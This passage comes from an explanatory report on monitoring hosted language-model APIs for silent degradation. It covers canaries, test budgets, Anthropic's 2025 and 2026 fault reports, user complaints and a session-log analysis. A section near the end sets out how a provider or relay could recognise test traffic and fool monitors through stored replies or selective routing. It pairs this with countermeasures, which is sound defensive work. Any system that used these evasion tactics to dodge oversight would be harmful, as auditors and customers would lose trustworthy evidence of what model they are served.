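| Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1,663 |
| Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Under 0.002% | Under 0.01% | Over 700,000 |

Sampling a faulty reply reveals the fault only if the reply is recognisably wrong. Another bug in the same period occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A monitor can search every reply for unexpected characters, and a single match is worth investigating. This check costs nothing extra when the replies come from tests the operator already runs.

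A fault that only makes answers somewhat worse is much harder to detect. Suppose the affected replies score 20 points lower than normal. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 3.2 points, and detecting this takes about 1,900 runs. If it affects 0.8%, the average falls by only 0.16 points, and detection takes about 750,000 runs. The number of runs needed is proportional to $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of requests affected, so detecting a fault while it is still small is rarely affordable.

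The formula for $P$ also assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. Anthropic says its routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. In the extreme case, all 20 of a monitor's requests reach the same server, and the chance of hitting the fault is 16% instead of 97%. If the requests form four independent groups of five, each sent to one server, the chance is about 50%.

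Sticky routing can also make a fault look worse than it is. If all of a monitor's requests reach a faulty server, every reply will be affected, and the monitor may report a general breakdown while most users notice nothing.

The operator should therefore start a new conversation for each test and spread the tests over several accounts and regions. In its report, Anthropic doesn't explain what tied a user to a server, so varying only one of these may not be enough. Testing the same model on different platforms as separate endpoints also helps. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bug that produced stray characters affected its own API but not the versions sold through other companies.

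**The time of day** matters because the 16% figure applies to a single hour. A test at the same time every morning could miss a fault that is worst in the evening. Spreading each day's requests over 24 hours reduces that risk and keeps the daily scores comparable. For example, a tracker with 48 tasks could run two every hour, at random minutes. The operator should record the account, region and time of every reply, because a fault that disappears in the overall average may be obvious within one account, region or time period.

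### Cheap checks every hour and a scored suite every week

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using frequent cheap checks to trigger a more thorough investigation when they detect a change.

In such a *two-stage design*, the canary runs every hour, and the suite runs once a week and after every confirmed alarm. The weekly runs are necessary because a canary can miss some changes, such as a new filter that acts only on certain requests. They also build the baseline that the operator needs after an alarm.

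The main benefit of a canary is that the operator can save most testing for when something has changed. If a canary had detected the four-day fault within a few hours, the operator would have had time to run the 2,150 tasks once, for $4,300 to $6,400, instead of testing at that rate all year. But the canary has to go through the same product or API as the suite. The April instruction was part of Claude Code, so a canary on the API would not have detected it.

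The public dashboard AI Stupid Level uses a similar arrangement but runs its scored suites on a fixed schedule. According to its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, in November 2026 it was testing 25 models with a coding suite every four hours, reasoning and tool-use suites every day, and a canary every hour. The canary consists of two scored prompts, each run twice. It raises an alarm if the average score over the last 6 or 24 hours is at least 12 points below the previous week's and the difference is significant at the 1% level.

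When the operators inserted an artificial drop from 100 to 50 into past data, this canary detected it all 22 times, with a median delay of four hours, but it would usually miss a 3-point drop. The coding suite makes 294 attempts per model each day, but each run contains only seven tasks, so the scores are more precise for those tasks than for coding in general.

### A budget for 20 endpoints

Suppose an operator monitors 20 endpoints. Five return logprobs, nine have border inputs, and six serve reasoning models that support neither method. For these six, the operator uses multiple-choice questions like those of Miao and colleagues as the canary and spreads 250 requests over each day.

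The scored suite has 60 items, each run five times. Each request uses 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, or 2,000 output tokens for a reasoning model. At the prices used throughout the budget, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one run of the suite costs $1.53 for an ordinary endpoint and $7.65 for a reasoning one. After an alarm, the operator runs each item 25 times instead of five. The budget allows for 48 alarms a year, based on the rate of suspected changes in the B3IT trial.

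| Item | Endpoints | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob canary, one request an hour | 5 | $1 |
| B3IT canary, 15 requests an hour | 9 | $20 |
| Multiple-choice canary, 250 requests a day of 30 input and 200 output tokens | 6 | $1,360 |
| Weekly suite, ordinary endpoints | 14 | $1,110 |
| Weekly suite, reasoning endpoints | 6 | $2,390 |
| Larger suite after 48 alarms | 20 | $810 |
| **Total** | **20** | **About $5,700** |

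This is about $24 per endpoint per month. The six reasoning endpoints account for three-quarters of the total. Running the suite daily instead of weekly would cost about $24,600 a year, and running it hourly about $590,000. Running a benchmark like MarginLab's on just one product, at API prices, would cost more than six times the entire budget.

At a pass rate of 72%, one weekly run of 300 requests can detect a drop of about seven percentage points with 80% power if the baseline is known exactly. The larger run after an alarm can detect a drop of about four points against a baseline of ten earlier weekly runs. Detecting smaller drops takes more requests, and the cost of the suite rises in proportion.

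False alarms can add a lot to the cost. Even checking each of the 20 endpoints once a day at a 5% threshold would produce about 365 false alarms a year. Running the larger suite after each one would cost about $6,100, more than the original budget. Repeating the canary at the same threshold, and running the suite only if the alarm recurs, would reduce the false alarms to about 18 and the cost to about $300.

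The budget leaves out staff time, which may cost more than the requests. If someone spends two hours investigating each of the 48 alarms, that alone takes 96 hours a year.

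## How much do user complaints and crowd-sourced dashboards reveal?

Users of a popular model send far more requests than any monitor can afford to send, and they use it in ways that no test designer has thought of. In September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published reports on faults in its service that users had noticed before the company's own tests detected them. But in both cases, users could not reliably identify the cause or measure the size of the decline in quality.

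### Ratings, report counters and session logs

Code Canary collects developers' subjective ratings of their coding sessions and pools them on a public dashboard. According to Benenson (2026), in *Introducing: Code Canary*, the service never receives the developers' code and anonymizes the data before displaying it. Benenson also notes that Anthropic has its own survey data but keeps it private.

A rating system has an advantage over a forum because people can record good sessions as well as bad ones. If they do, the dashboard can show the share of sessions that went badly, not just a count of complaints. But developers who install such a tool are probably more worried about quality than most, and some may rate a session only when it annoys them.

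Outage sites list reports and official notices for many services. The official notices aren't independent evidence. For the 2025 incident, IsDown (2025) repeated the messages on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025). One message, dated 9 September, says that Anthropic had opened the incident the week before, about a month after the first bug began.

Session logs provide more objective data. Claude Code saves these logs on the user's machine, and a program called *Claude Vitals* uses them to calculate measures such as the share of commands that succeed and the cost of each successful edit.

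AI Stupid Level, the dashboard with an hourly canary, advertises its results as "Not votes, measurements". It runs each coding task seven times and gives models the same rank when the difference between them is within the noise. AI Stupid Level says readers can reproduce the scoring with their own API keys, but its *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) withholds the live tasks and hidden tests. The site takes no money from model providers, but it sells a service that sends each request to whichever model currently tests best, so it benefits if customers believe that quality varies.

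The site had 75 detectors for lasting declines, one for each of three test suites on each of 25 models. On 8 November 2026, none had fired. This could mean that no model had declined much, or that the detectors weren't sensitive enough.

People often build these tools when they already suspect a decline, which is too late to record a baseline. AI Stupid Level ran its first test on 8 August 2025, three days after the first of that summer's bugs. Benenson announced Code Canary on 11 March 2026, a week after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

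### The 2025 bugs

The table lists the six faults that Anthropic described in its two reports.

| Fault | Active | Affected | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; fix deployed 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse replies |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
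| Faulty choice of tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5 (until 4 September), probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
| Lost reasoning history | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | The same, after an hour's idle time | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out early |
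| Limits on message length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Users began reporting worse replies in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. A routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and some users complain in any month, so the bug may not have caused all the reports.

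The evidence from later in the month is stronger. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests across its servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Negative reports spiked the same day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change, which had seemed routine.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many requests. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. A large group of users can therefore encounter a fault that a monitor sending 20 requests would probably miss.

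Anthropic gave several reasons why its own checks had failed. It had relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

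The token bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic found the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug then led Anthropic to reverse the change there eight days later.

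One public notice covered only part of the problem. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.1 had been worse for some requests over 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. These dates match the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A Sonnet user who relied on the notice could have concluded that Sonnet was unaffected.

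Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and develop tests that better distinguish working from broken software. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It replaced the approximate method of finding tokens with an exact one and began checking for unexpected characters before releasing new software.

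### The 2026 product changes

The faults of March and April 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic found that the API was unaffected.

In its tests, Anthropic had seen slightly lower intelligence at medium reasoning effort, and it accepted this in return for faster replies. It later called this the wrong trade-off. The company had announced the new default in a dialog inside the product, and a spokesperson said publicly that it was also in the changelog, according to Fortune (2026). The update therefore wasn't strictly silent, but many users may not have known about it. A developer on Hacker News wrote that he learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it more visible.

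The second fault was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. An update on 26 March was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted all but the latest reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

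The same bug prevented the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Someone sorting complaints by subject would probably have grouped the forgetfulness and the usage limits separately, although they had one cause.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Idle sessions were common for some users. Willison had 11 open when he read the report, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recently started ones.

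Users didn't identify the third fault, a new instruction limiting message length. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

The company promised that more staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run broad evaluations for each model before changing the system prompt, and gradually introduce any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. It said the fixes were possible because users had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

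About seven weeks passed between the first change and the published explanation, as a software executive pointed out to LeadDev. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that some users had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### What the public trackers showed

On 6 April 2026, while the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* wrote that MarginLab's tracker for Opus 4.6 "is reporting Nominal". The tracker runs in Claude Code, so it tested the right product, but it could easily have missed both faults.

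A benchmark task that runs without an hour's pause never triggers the caching bug. The effect of lower effort may have been too small to detect with 50 tasks a day. If MarginLab set the effort level itself instead of using the default, the lower default would not have affected its tests. The instruction about message length was added ten days after the comment.

AI Stupid Level tests models through their providers' APIs, so it could not have detected any of the three faults. A normal result would have been correct for API customers but misleading for Claude Code users.

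MarginLab has no data on the 2025 incident because its tracker didn't exist yet. AI Stupid Level was running by then, but its current detectors need ten days of results, and a detector with that requirement would have recorded its baseline while the routing bug was active.

### The analysis of 6,852 session files

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis on GitHub that became the best-known evidence against Claude Code. She claimed the tool could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. According to TechRadar, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

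The analysis covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from the logs of benvanik, the user who posted it. The data therefore seem to come mainly from one very heavy user, regardless of how many colleagues agreed with the conclusions.

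The logs run from 30 January to 1 April 2026. They show a large shift in how Claude worked:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

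The first three measures describe Claude's behaviour and don't depend on the user's mood. They don't directly measure code quality, but a programmer who edits files without reading them is likely to make more mistakes.

The analysis also estimated how much Claude was reasoning. From early March, Claude Code no longer stored the reasoning in readable form, but each block still had a signature, a string whose length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning where both were visible. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters up to 8 February to about 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

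The report attributed Claude's worse work to this reduction in reasoning. It noted that the decline coincided with the rollout of a setting that hid the reasoning, but it estimated that most of the reduction came before the rollout and argued that the setting then hid the reduction from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting only hides reasoning from the display and doesn't affect how much the model does. He confirmed two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. The model began setting its own thinking length on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and the default effort fell to medium in early March.

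The new model is an important alternative explanation. Sessions from before its release must have used an older model, and they supplied most or all of the baseline for reasoning length. The comparison may therefore be partly between two models rather than between good and bad versions of one model.

The user's work also changed. After a productive February running one to three sessions at a time, he began running between five and ten or more in early March, across ten projects. In some of these sessions, helper agents did research for the main agent. If a helper read a file and the main agent edited it, the analysis may have counted an edit without a prior read.

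Some of the figures are unreliable. The analysis counts 1,498 API requests in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes the 80-fold rise partly to wasted work. But the report's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone, ten times the requests it lists for January and February combined. The early request logs are probably incomplete, which would greatly exaggerate the increase.

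A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and, according to the report, never before that date. The user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, and the report doesn't establish that it was already running in February. The total is also doubtful, since the counts by category add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*, the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes, though Anthropic's report doesn't verify all of her claims. The dates match less closely. The number of reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later, before any of the three changes. The caching bug overlaps only the last week of the logs, and the limits on message length came after the logs end.

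Anthropic confirmed that it had changed settings in ways that could reduce reasoning, and that lower effort had made Claude Code worse for some users. It did not confirm the report's estimate of how much reasoning had fallen, or its suggestion that the amount of reasoning depended on server load. Some users read a later comment by bcherny as admitting that the model sometimes allocated too little reasoning, but Anthropic's April report doesn't list that among the causes.

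*Claude Vitals* uses several of the analysis's figures from before and after the supposed decline as thresholds. It rates 35.9 prompts per session as good and 27.9 as bad, and a daily cost of $12 as good and $1,504 as bad. A developer who prefers short sessions or runs many agents could get a bad rating even when the model is working perfectly. The developer's own earlier sessions on similar work would be a better baseline.

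### Why complaints can rise when quality doesn't fall

The number of complaints depends on how many people use a product and how ready they are to complain, as well as on its quality. In these invented figures, the real fault produces the smallest increase:

| Situation | Sessions a day | Go badly | Bad sessions that lead to a complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 100 |
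| Fault | 100,000 | 12% | 1% | 120 |
| More users | 150,000 | 10% | 1% | 150 |
| Widely shared complaint | 100,000 | 10% | 2% | 200 |

A complaint counter doesn't divide complaints by the total number of sessions, which only the provider knows. The count therefore rises as the number of users grows, and a fault can go unnoticed if usage falls at the same time.

The last row is an example of contagion. People who read that a model has got worse start to notice failures they would have ignored before, and they have a place to report them. Theories about providers' motives can have the same effect. Benenson mentions a theory that providers move computing power from existing models to training before a release. Someone who believes this may look for signs of decline whenever a release seems near. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load,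 but outsiders can't use complaints to check this.

*Self-selection* means that people who report a problem aren't typical of users as a whole. The person who started the April thread on Hacker News had needed to give Claude more and more written guidance since about mid-March, and went online to find others with the same experience. He noticed the problem before he searched, so his observation may well be sound. But satisfied users had no reason to search, so the thread attracted those who agreed with him.

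**Harder tasks and higher expectations** can make an unchanged model seem worse. Good results encourage people to attempt more, as the heavy user did when he expanded from a few sessions to many. Early impressive results also set a standard that later ones may not meet. In his prompts, the word "great" fell from 3.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 words, which is good evidence that he was less satisfied. But he would probably have written the same way if he had mistakenly believed Claude was worse.

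Asking users to rate randomly chosen sessions would remove some of these biases. If most users answered, the share of sessions rated bad would not depend on how many people were complaining online. Detecting a rise in that share from 10% to 12% with 80% power would take about 3,800 ratings before the change and the same number after it. Anthropic could collect these ratings from its own users far more easily than an outside site could. Random sampling can't correct for harder tasks or higher expectations, because these would affect the ratings themselves.

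### False alarms are hard to document

In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. This is the most prominent candidate for a false alarm, but the denial doesn't prove that the users were wrong. A provider can believe that its service is unchanged while a bug is degrading it, as happened in August 2025.

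A company can confirm a complaint by finding a single fault, but it would have to rule out every possible fault to refute one. Companies also have more reason to publish a detailed report when they find a fault than when they find nothing. The confirmed cases therefore can't show what share of complaints is justified. Willison's impression in 2025 was that such claims are often unfounded, and neither of Anthropic's reports contradicts that.

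It is easier to show that an explanation for a complaint is false than to show that the complaint itself is false. For example, a reader of the analysis might have suspected that the setting that hid the reasoning caused the decline, because its rollout coincided with it. Cherny explained that users could turn the setting off, so someone could have chosen at random which sessions had it on, kept the model and effort level the same, and compared the number of reads per edit. If the setting made no difference, the test would have shown that this explanation was false, even though Claude Code really had become worse for another reason.

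### Turning a complaint into a test

Complaints are most useful as a source of new tests. For example, if users report that Claude forgets its plans after a break, an operator could open two identical sessions, leave one idle for more than an hour, and then send both the same request. With the caching bug, the idle session would have kept reprocessing text that the other could reuse, and the difference would have appeared in its token counts. The operator might have had to try several versions of the product, because a change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

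A complaint such as "Claude is lazy today" contains almost nothing to test. To be testable, a complaint should give the date and time, the product and its version, the model, the effort setting, and the full prompt and reply.

Complaints also come mostly from people who watch the model work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated process, a bad result may go unnoticed until several steps later. A business that runs such processes can't rely on public complaints to warn it.

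If complaints rise sharply, an operator can investigate as they would after a canary's alarm, but they can't tell from the number of complaints how large a decline is. In April 2026, even the company that ran the service had to remove the length limits and test again to learn how much they had reduced performance.

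## Can a provider recognise the monitor and treat it differently?

The methods described so far assume that a test request gets the same treatment as a customer's. But a provider can read every prompt it receives and knows which account sent it, so it could treat tests differently. A provider might change its service without thinking about monitors, tune its models to public tests, or single out test traffic. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

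**Changes made without thinking about monitors** are well documented. Parasail confirmed its hardware switch, Together AI announced its redirected model, and Anthropic published reports on its faults. Nothing suggests that these companies were trying to avoid detection.

**Tuning to public tests** means adjusting a model to do well on known test items while its behaviour on other inputs changes. Abraham and Bucknall describe this as a risk for any rule that ties a provider's duties to a fixed set of tests, but they report no case of it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning let a weaker model pass a fingerprint check, which shows only that such tuning is possible.

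**Singling out test traffic** means recognising a test and answering it with a better model or a stored reply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to resist this, and Miao and colleagues also consider it. Neither paper reports catching a provider doing it.

Some sellers apparently don't treat tests differently from other requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested unofficial resellers on MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. In a separate fingerprint check, 11 of 24 endpoints failed. A seller that sent recognisable tests to the genuine model would have done much better. However, a seller that successfully evades tests looks just like an honest one, so we can't tell from these results how common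 evasion is.

### What makes a test easy to recognise

A provider could detect a monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for a single token in reply, because few customers do this. It would only need to look for short prompts that one account keeps repeating. Border inputs have the same weakness, as does an audit with Miao and colleagues' method, which sends each of five fixed questions 50 times. Once researchers publish their prompts, a provider can also search for the exact text.

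Zhu and colleagues point out that prompt caching can help a provider recognise repeated tests. Servers often store computation from earlier prompts for reuse, and the cache shows which prompts have been sent before. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, describes prompt caching as an ordinary feature of its API, so having a cache is not evidence that a provider is trying to evade monitoring.

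If a provider returned a stored reply to every test it recognised, the effect would depend on the monitoring method. Logprobs would stop fluctuating, so a monitor that looks only for large shifts would detect no change. An operator can catch this by also checking for too little variation. With border inputs, a single stored reply would raise an alarm, because the same token would appear every time, as if the tie had broken. A cache between the monitor and the model could have either effect, even if no one meant to interfere with the tests.

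Selective routing is harder to notice because the replies come from a real model and vary naturally. Suppose a relay sends 30% of ordinary requests to a cheaper model but recognises 90% of tests and always sends those to the genuine model. Only 3% of test requests then reach the cheaper model. The monitor's estimate of the diverted share would be ten times too low, and it would need about 100 times as many runs to detect a drop in the average score.

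A relay that recognises only some of the prompts can still fail the test. If it uses the genuine model to answer four of Miao and colleagues' five questions, those four might each give a p-value of about 0.5. A p-value of 0.0001 on the fifth would still give a combined p-value of about 0.0005.

### What would evasion cost the provider?

Chauvin and colleagues argue that evading logprob tracking would not be worthwhile for a provider. Storing logprobs for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and storing them only for short prompts would lead monitors to use longer, more expensive ones. Either approach could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and being caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

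The memory argument holds only if the provider has to store answers to every possible prompt. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and each stored answer takes 160 bytes. Storing answers to all one-token prompts would take 16 megabytes, while storing answers to all three-token prompts would take 160 petabytes. But a provider that has noticed a monitor repeating one prompt needs to store answers only for that prompt.

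Longer prompts don't cost the monitor much either. At the same prices, hourly tracking with the longest prompt Chauvin and colleagues tried (33 tokens) would cost about $1 a year instead of 14 cents.

Selective routing could be expensive for a developer that has replaced a model, because it would have to keep the old one running just for tests. A relay can simply buy the genuine reply. Miao and colleagues put the cost of one 250-request audit at 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. A relay would pay about the same to answer it honestly, so a cheaper audit is also cheaper to evade.

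A large developer has far more reputation to lose than an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 such resellers, 15 of them run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written. Large developers may also have little reason to hide updates at present. Nebius, for instance, told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. Providers would have more reason to hide changes if detection had legal consequences, as it would under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for mandatory disclosure and re-evaluation.

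### The 16-token minimum

The clearest documented obstacle to one-token monitoring is a publicly visible rule that sets a minimum of 16 output tokens on OpenRouter's endpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Chauvin and colleagues noticed it when their one-token requests for logprobs started to fail between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025. OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests.

According to the error message, `max_output_tokens` was below its minimum of 16. OpenAI lists the same minimum for a parameter of that name in its Responses API, while OpenRouter's documented minimum is one token. OpenRouter may therefore have started passing these requests through the Responses API that day, but neither company has confirmed this.

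No motive is known. The error would affect any customer who asked for a very short reply, so it is weak evidence that the provider is trying to block monitors. A monitor can cheaply avoid the error by requesting 16 tokens and reading only the first token's logprobs.

### Making tests resemble ordinary use

Zhu and colleagues take prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots and send each one to the API only once. For each prompt, they also generate many replies with their own copy of the model. They score every reply by how highly the local copy ranked its tokens, then record $r$, the share of local replies that score lower than the API's reply.

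If the API serves the same model, the values of $r$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures how far $n$ values, sorted from the smallest, $r_1$, to the largest, $r_n$, depart from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts with values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the statistic is 0.02. With values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.61, which is significant at the 5% level. A real test would use many more prompts.

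The method works only for open-weight models, because the tester needs a copy of the model. The cost can still be low. Mei and colleagues, who also use one reply per prompt and score it locally, report a cost of less than $0.16 for 200 requests, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

For closed models, *KBF* uses obscure factual questions with numerical answers. It keeps the questions that the official endpoint answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong, because other models are less likely to give the same answer. An operator can generate new questions privately. In one run, 3,696 questions for six models cost $7.07. An audit costs $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, so daily audits would cost about $88 and $245 a year.

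The questions normally arrive in batches of up to ten, which might look odd to a provider, but *KBF* also worked when the researchers reworded the questions and sent them one at a time. The paper doesn't claim that the method is secure against a relay that recognises every test. By design, the method can also miss silent updates such as a new system prompt.

**Ordinary customer accounts** make it harder for a provider to identify a monitor from the account that sends its requests. The operator can pay the normal price through several accounts and send requests at irregular times, as far as the provider's terms allow. If the operator accepted free credits from a developer, the developer would know which account to watch. The operator also has to record each account's permissions. OpenAI's API, for example, has separate access programmes for cybersecurity work, so two legitimate accounts may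 get different replies.

The operator could test directly for special treatment by comparing the monitoring accounts' results with **replies pooled from real users**, volunteers who each send one task from their own account. If volunteers' requests succeed 60% of the time and the monitor's succeed 70% of the time, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 350 replies from each group. The provider couldn't easily recognise 350 customers who each send one ordinary-looking request.

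Recruiting volunteers takes time, and their everyday conversations may contain private information and are hard to compare. *AgentProv* found that differences in system prompts alone can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that a provider has swapped the model. The volunteers should therefore all use the same prompt and settings, in new conversations.

### Secret items and public checks

Keeping test items secret makes it harder to tune a model to them, but it also prevents others from finding mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor could see the questions in the 2023 study of GPT-4, which allowed them to discover that it had used only prime numbers. If the questions had been secret, the apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability might have gone unchallenged.

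The provider receives every item the monitor sends, so items are never fully secret from it. OpenAI's Responses API also stores responses by default, for at least 30 days unless an exception applies. Even with storage turned off, the provider has still seen the prompt, so private items need replacing regularly.

A *split suite* compromises between secrecy and publication by combining a public part that anyone can inspect and run with a private part that the operator replaces in stages. The public part and a few long-lived private items stay the same so that results can be compared over time. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest rotating tests and giving qualified outsiders access to non-public ones, which they expect to reduce tuning but not eliminate it.

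Before using a private item, the operator can publish a hash of its text. When the operator later retires and publishes the item, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Each item should include a long random string that stays secret until then, or people could guess a short prompt by hashing likely candidates. The operator should also announce how many items each run will contain. Otherwise it could hash thousands of items and later reveal only those that make a provider look bad.

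Suppose an operator randomly splits 400 items into equal public and private parts and runs each item five times. Both parts score 70% at first. Six months later, the public part scores 74% and the private part 62%:

| Part | Runs | First score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Private | 1,000 | 70% | 62% | −8 |

By the simple standard-error formula, the 12-point difference between the changes is about four standard errors, too large to be due to chance. The public part alone would have suggested an improvement. But the difference doesn't prove deliberate tuning, because the public answers may have entered the training data by accident. The provider might also recognise the public prompts. The operator could test this by rewording them and sending them from a new account.

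The main drawback of a split suite is delay. A provider accused of a decline on private items can't check the evidence until the operator releases those items. Independent reviewers could examine them sooner under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

### Proof instead of suspicion

Technical verification could replace some of this guesswork, but only if providers take part. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they examined lets outsiders confirm that the model behind its API is the one the developer evaluated.

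A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the weights. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes a lighter approach, which attaches a *commitment* to the reply. This is a short code, computed while the model generates the reply, that fixes a record of the model's internal activity before anyone chooses which sessions to check. Because the checks are random, a provider that recognised test prompts would still not know which replies will be examined.

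| Approach | What the provider must do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Content hashes, as at Replicate | Label every deployment and keep old ones available | Users must trust the host to run the labelled version |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, such as zkLLM | Compute a proof for each reply to be checked | Several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Inference codes, such as TOPLOC | Produce a code while generating the reply | Much cheaper, but still voluntary |
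| Committed traces | Attach a commitment to every reply and open those selected | No full cryptographic guarantee |

These methods verify only what the provider includes in them. A proof that covers the weights wouldn't reveal a new safety filter that blocks the reply afterwards, so a monitor would still have to test the service's behaviour.

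## Who should run the monitoring, and on what terms?

A monitor needs access to the service, independence from the provider, money, the ability to continue the same series of tests for years, and enough authority to get an explanation when it finds a change. No kind of organisation has all of these. The most workable arrangement is probably to split the work among an independent non-profit that runs frequent public tests, business customers that test their own applications, and a public body that can demand an explanation. But many providers' contracts restrict the kind of testing that the non-profit and the customers would do.

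### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Example | Access | Independence | Money and staying power | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | Full | None | Strong | Can fix the fault |
| Business customer | Any company that builds on an API | Its own account and traffic | Moderate, since it relies on the supplier | Lasts as long as the product | Can change supplier |
| Volunteer | DailyBench | Ordinary account | High | Weak | None |
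| Monitoring company | Project VAIL | Ordinary account | Depends on who pays | Lasts while customers pay | None |
| University group | Stanford CRFM | Ordinary account | Usually high | Often ends with a project | Reputation |
| Non-profit evaluator | CAIS | Ordinary account, or more by agreement | Depends on its donors | Depends on its donors | Reputation |
| Public body | European Commission | Can demand more than the API | High | Strong | Legal powers |

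Only the provider can see the weights, the routing and its own system prompt, or reverse a bad update. But users have noticed faults in Claude before Anthropic's own tests detected them, so outside monitoring is useful even when a provider tests its models in good faith.
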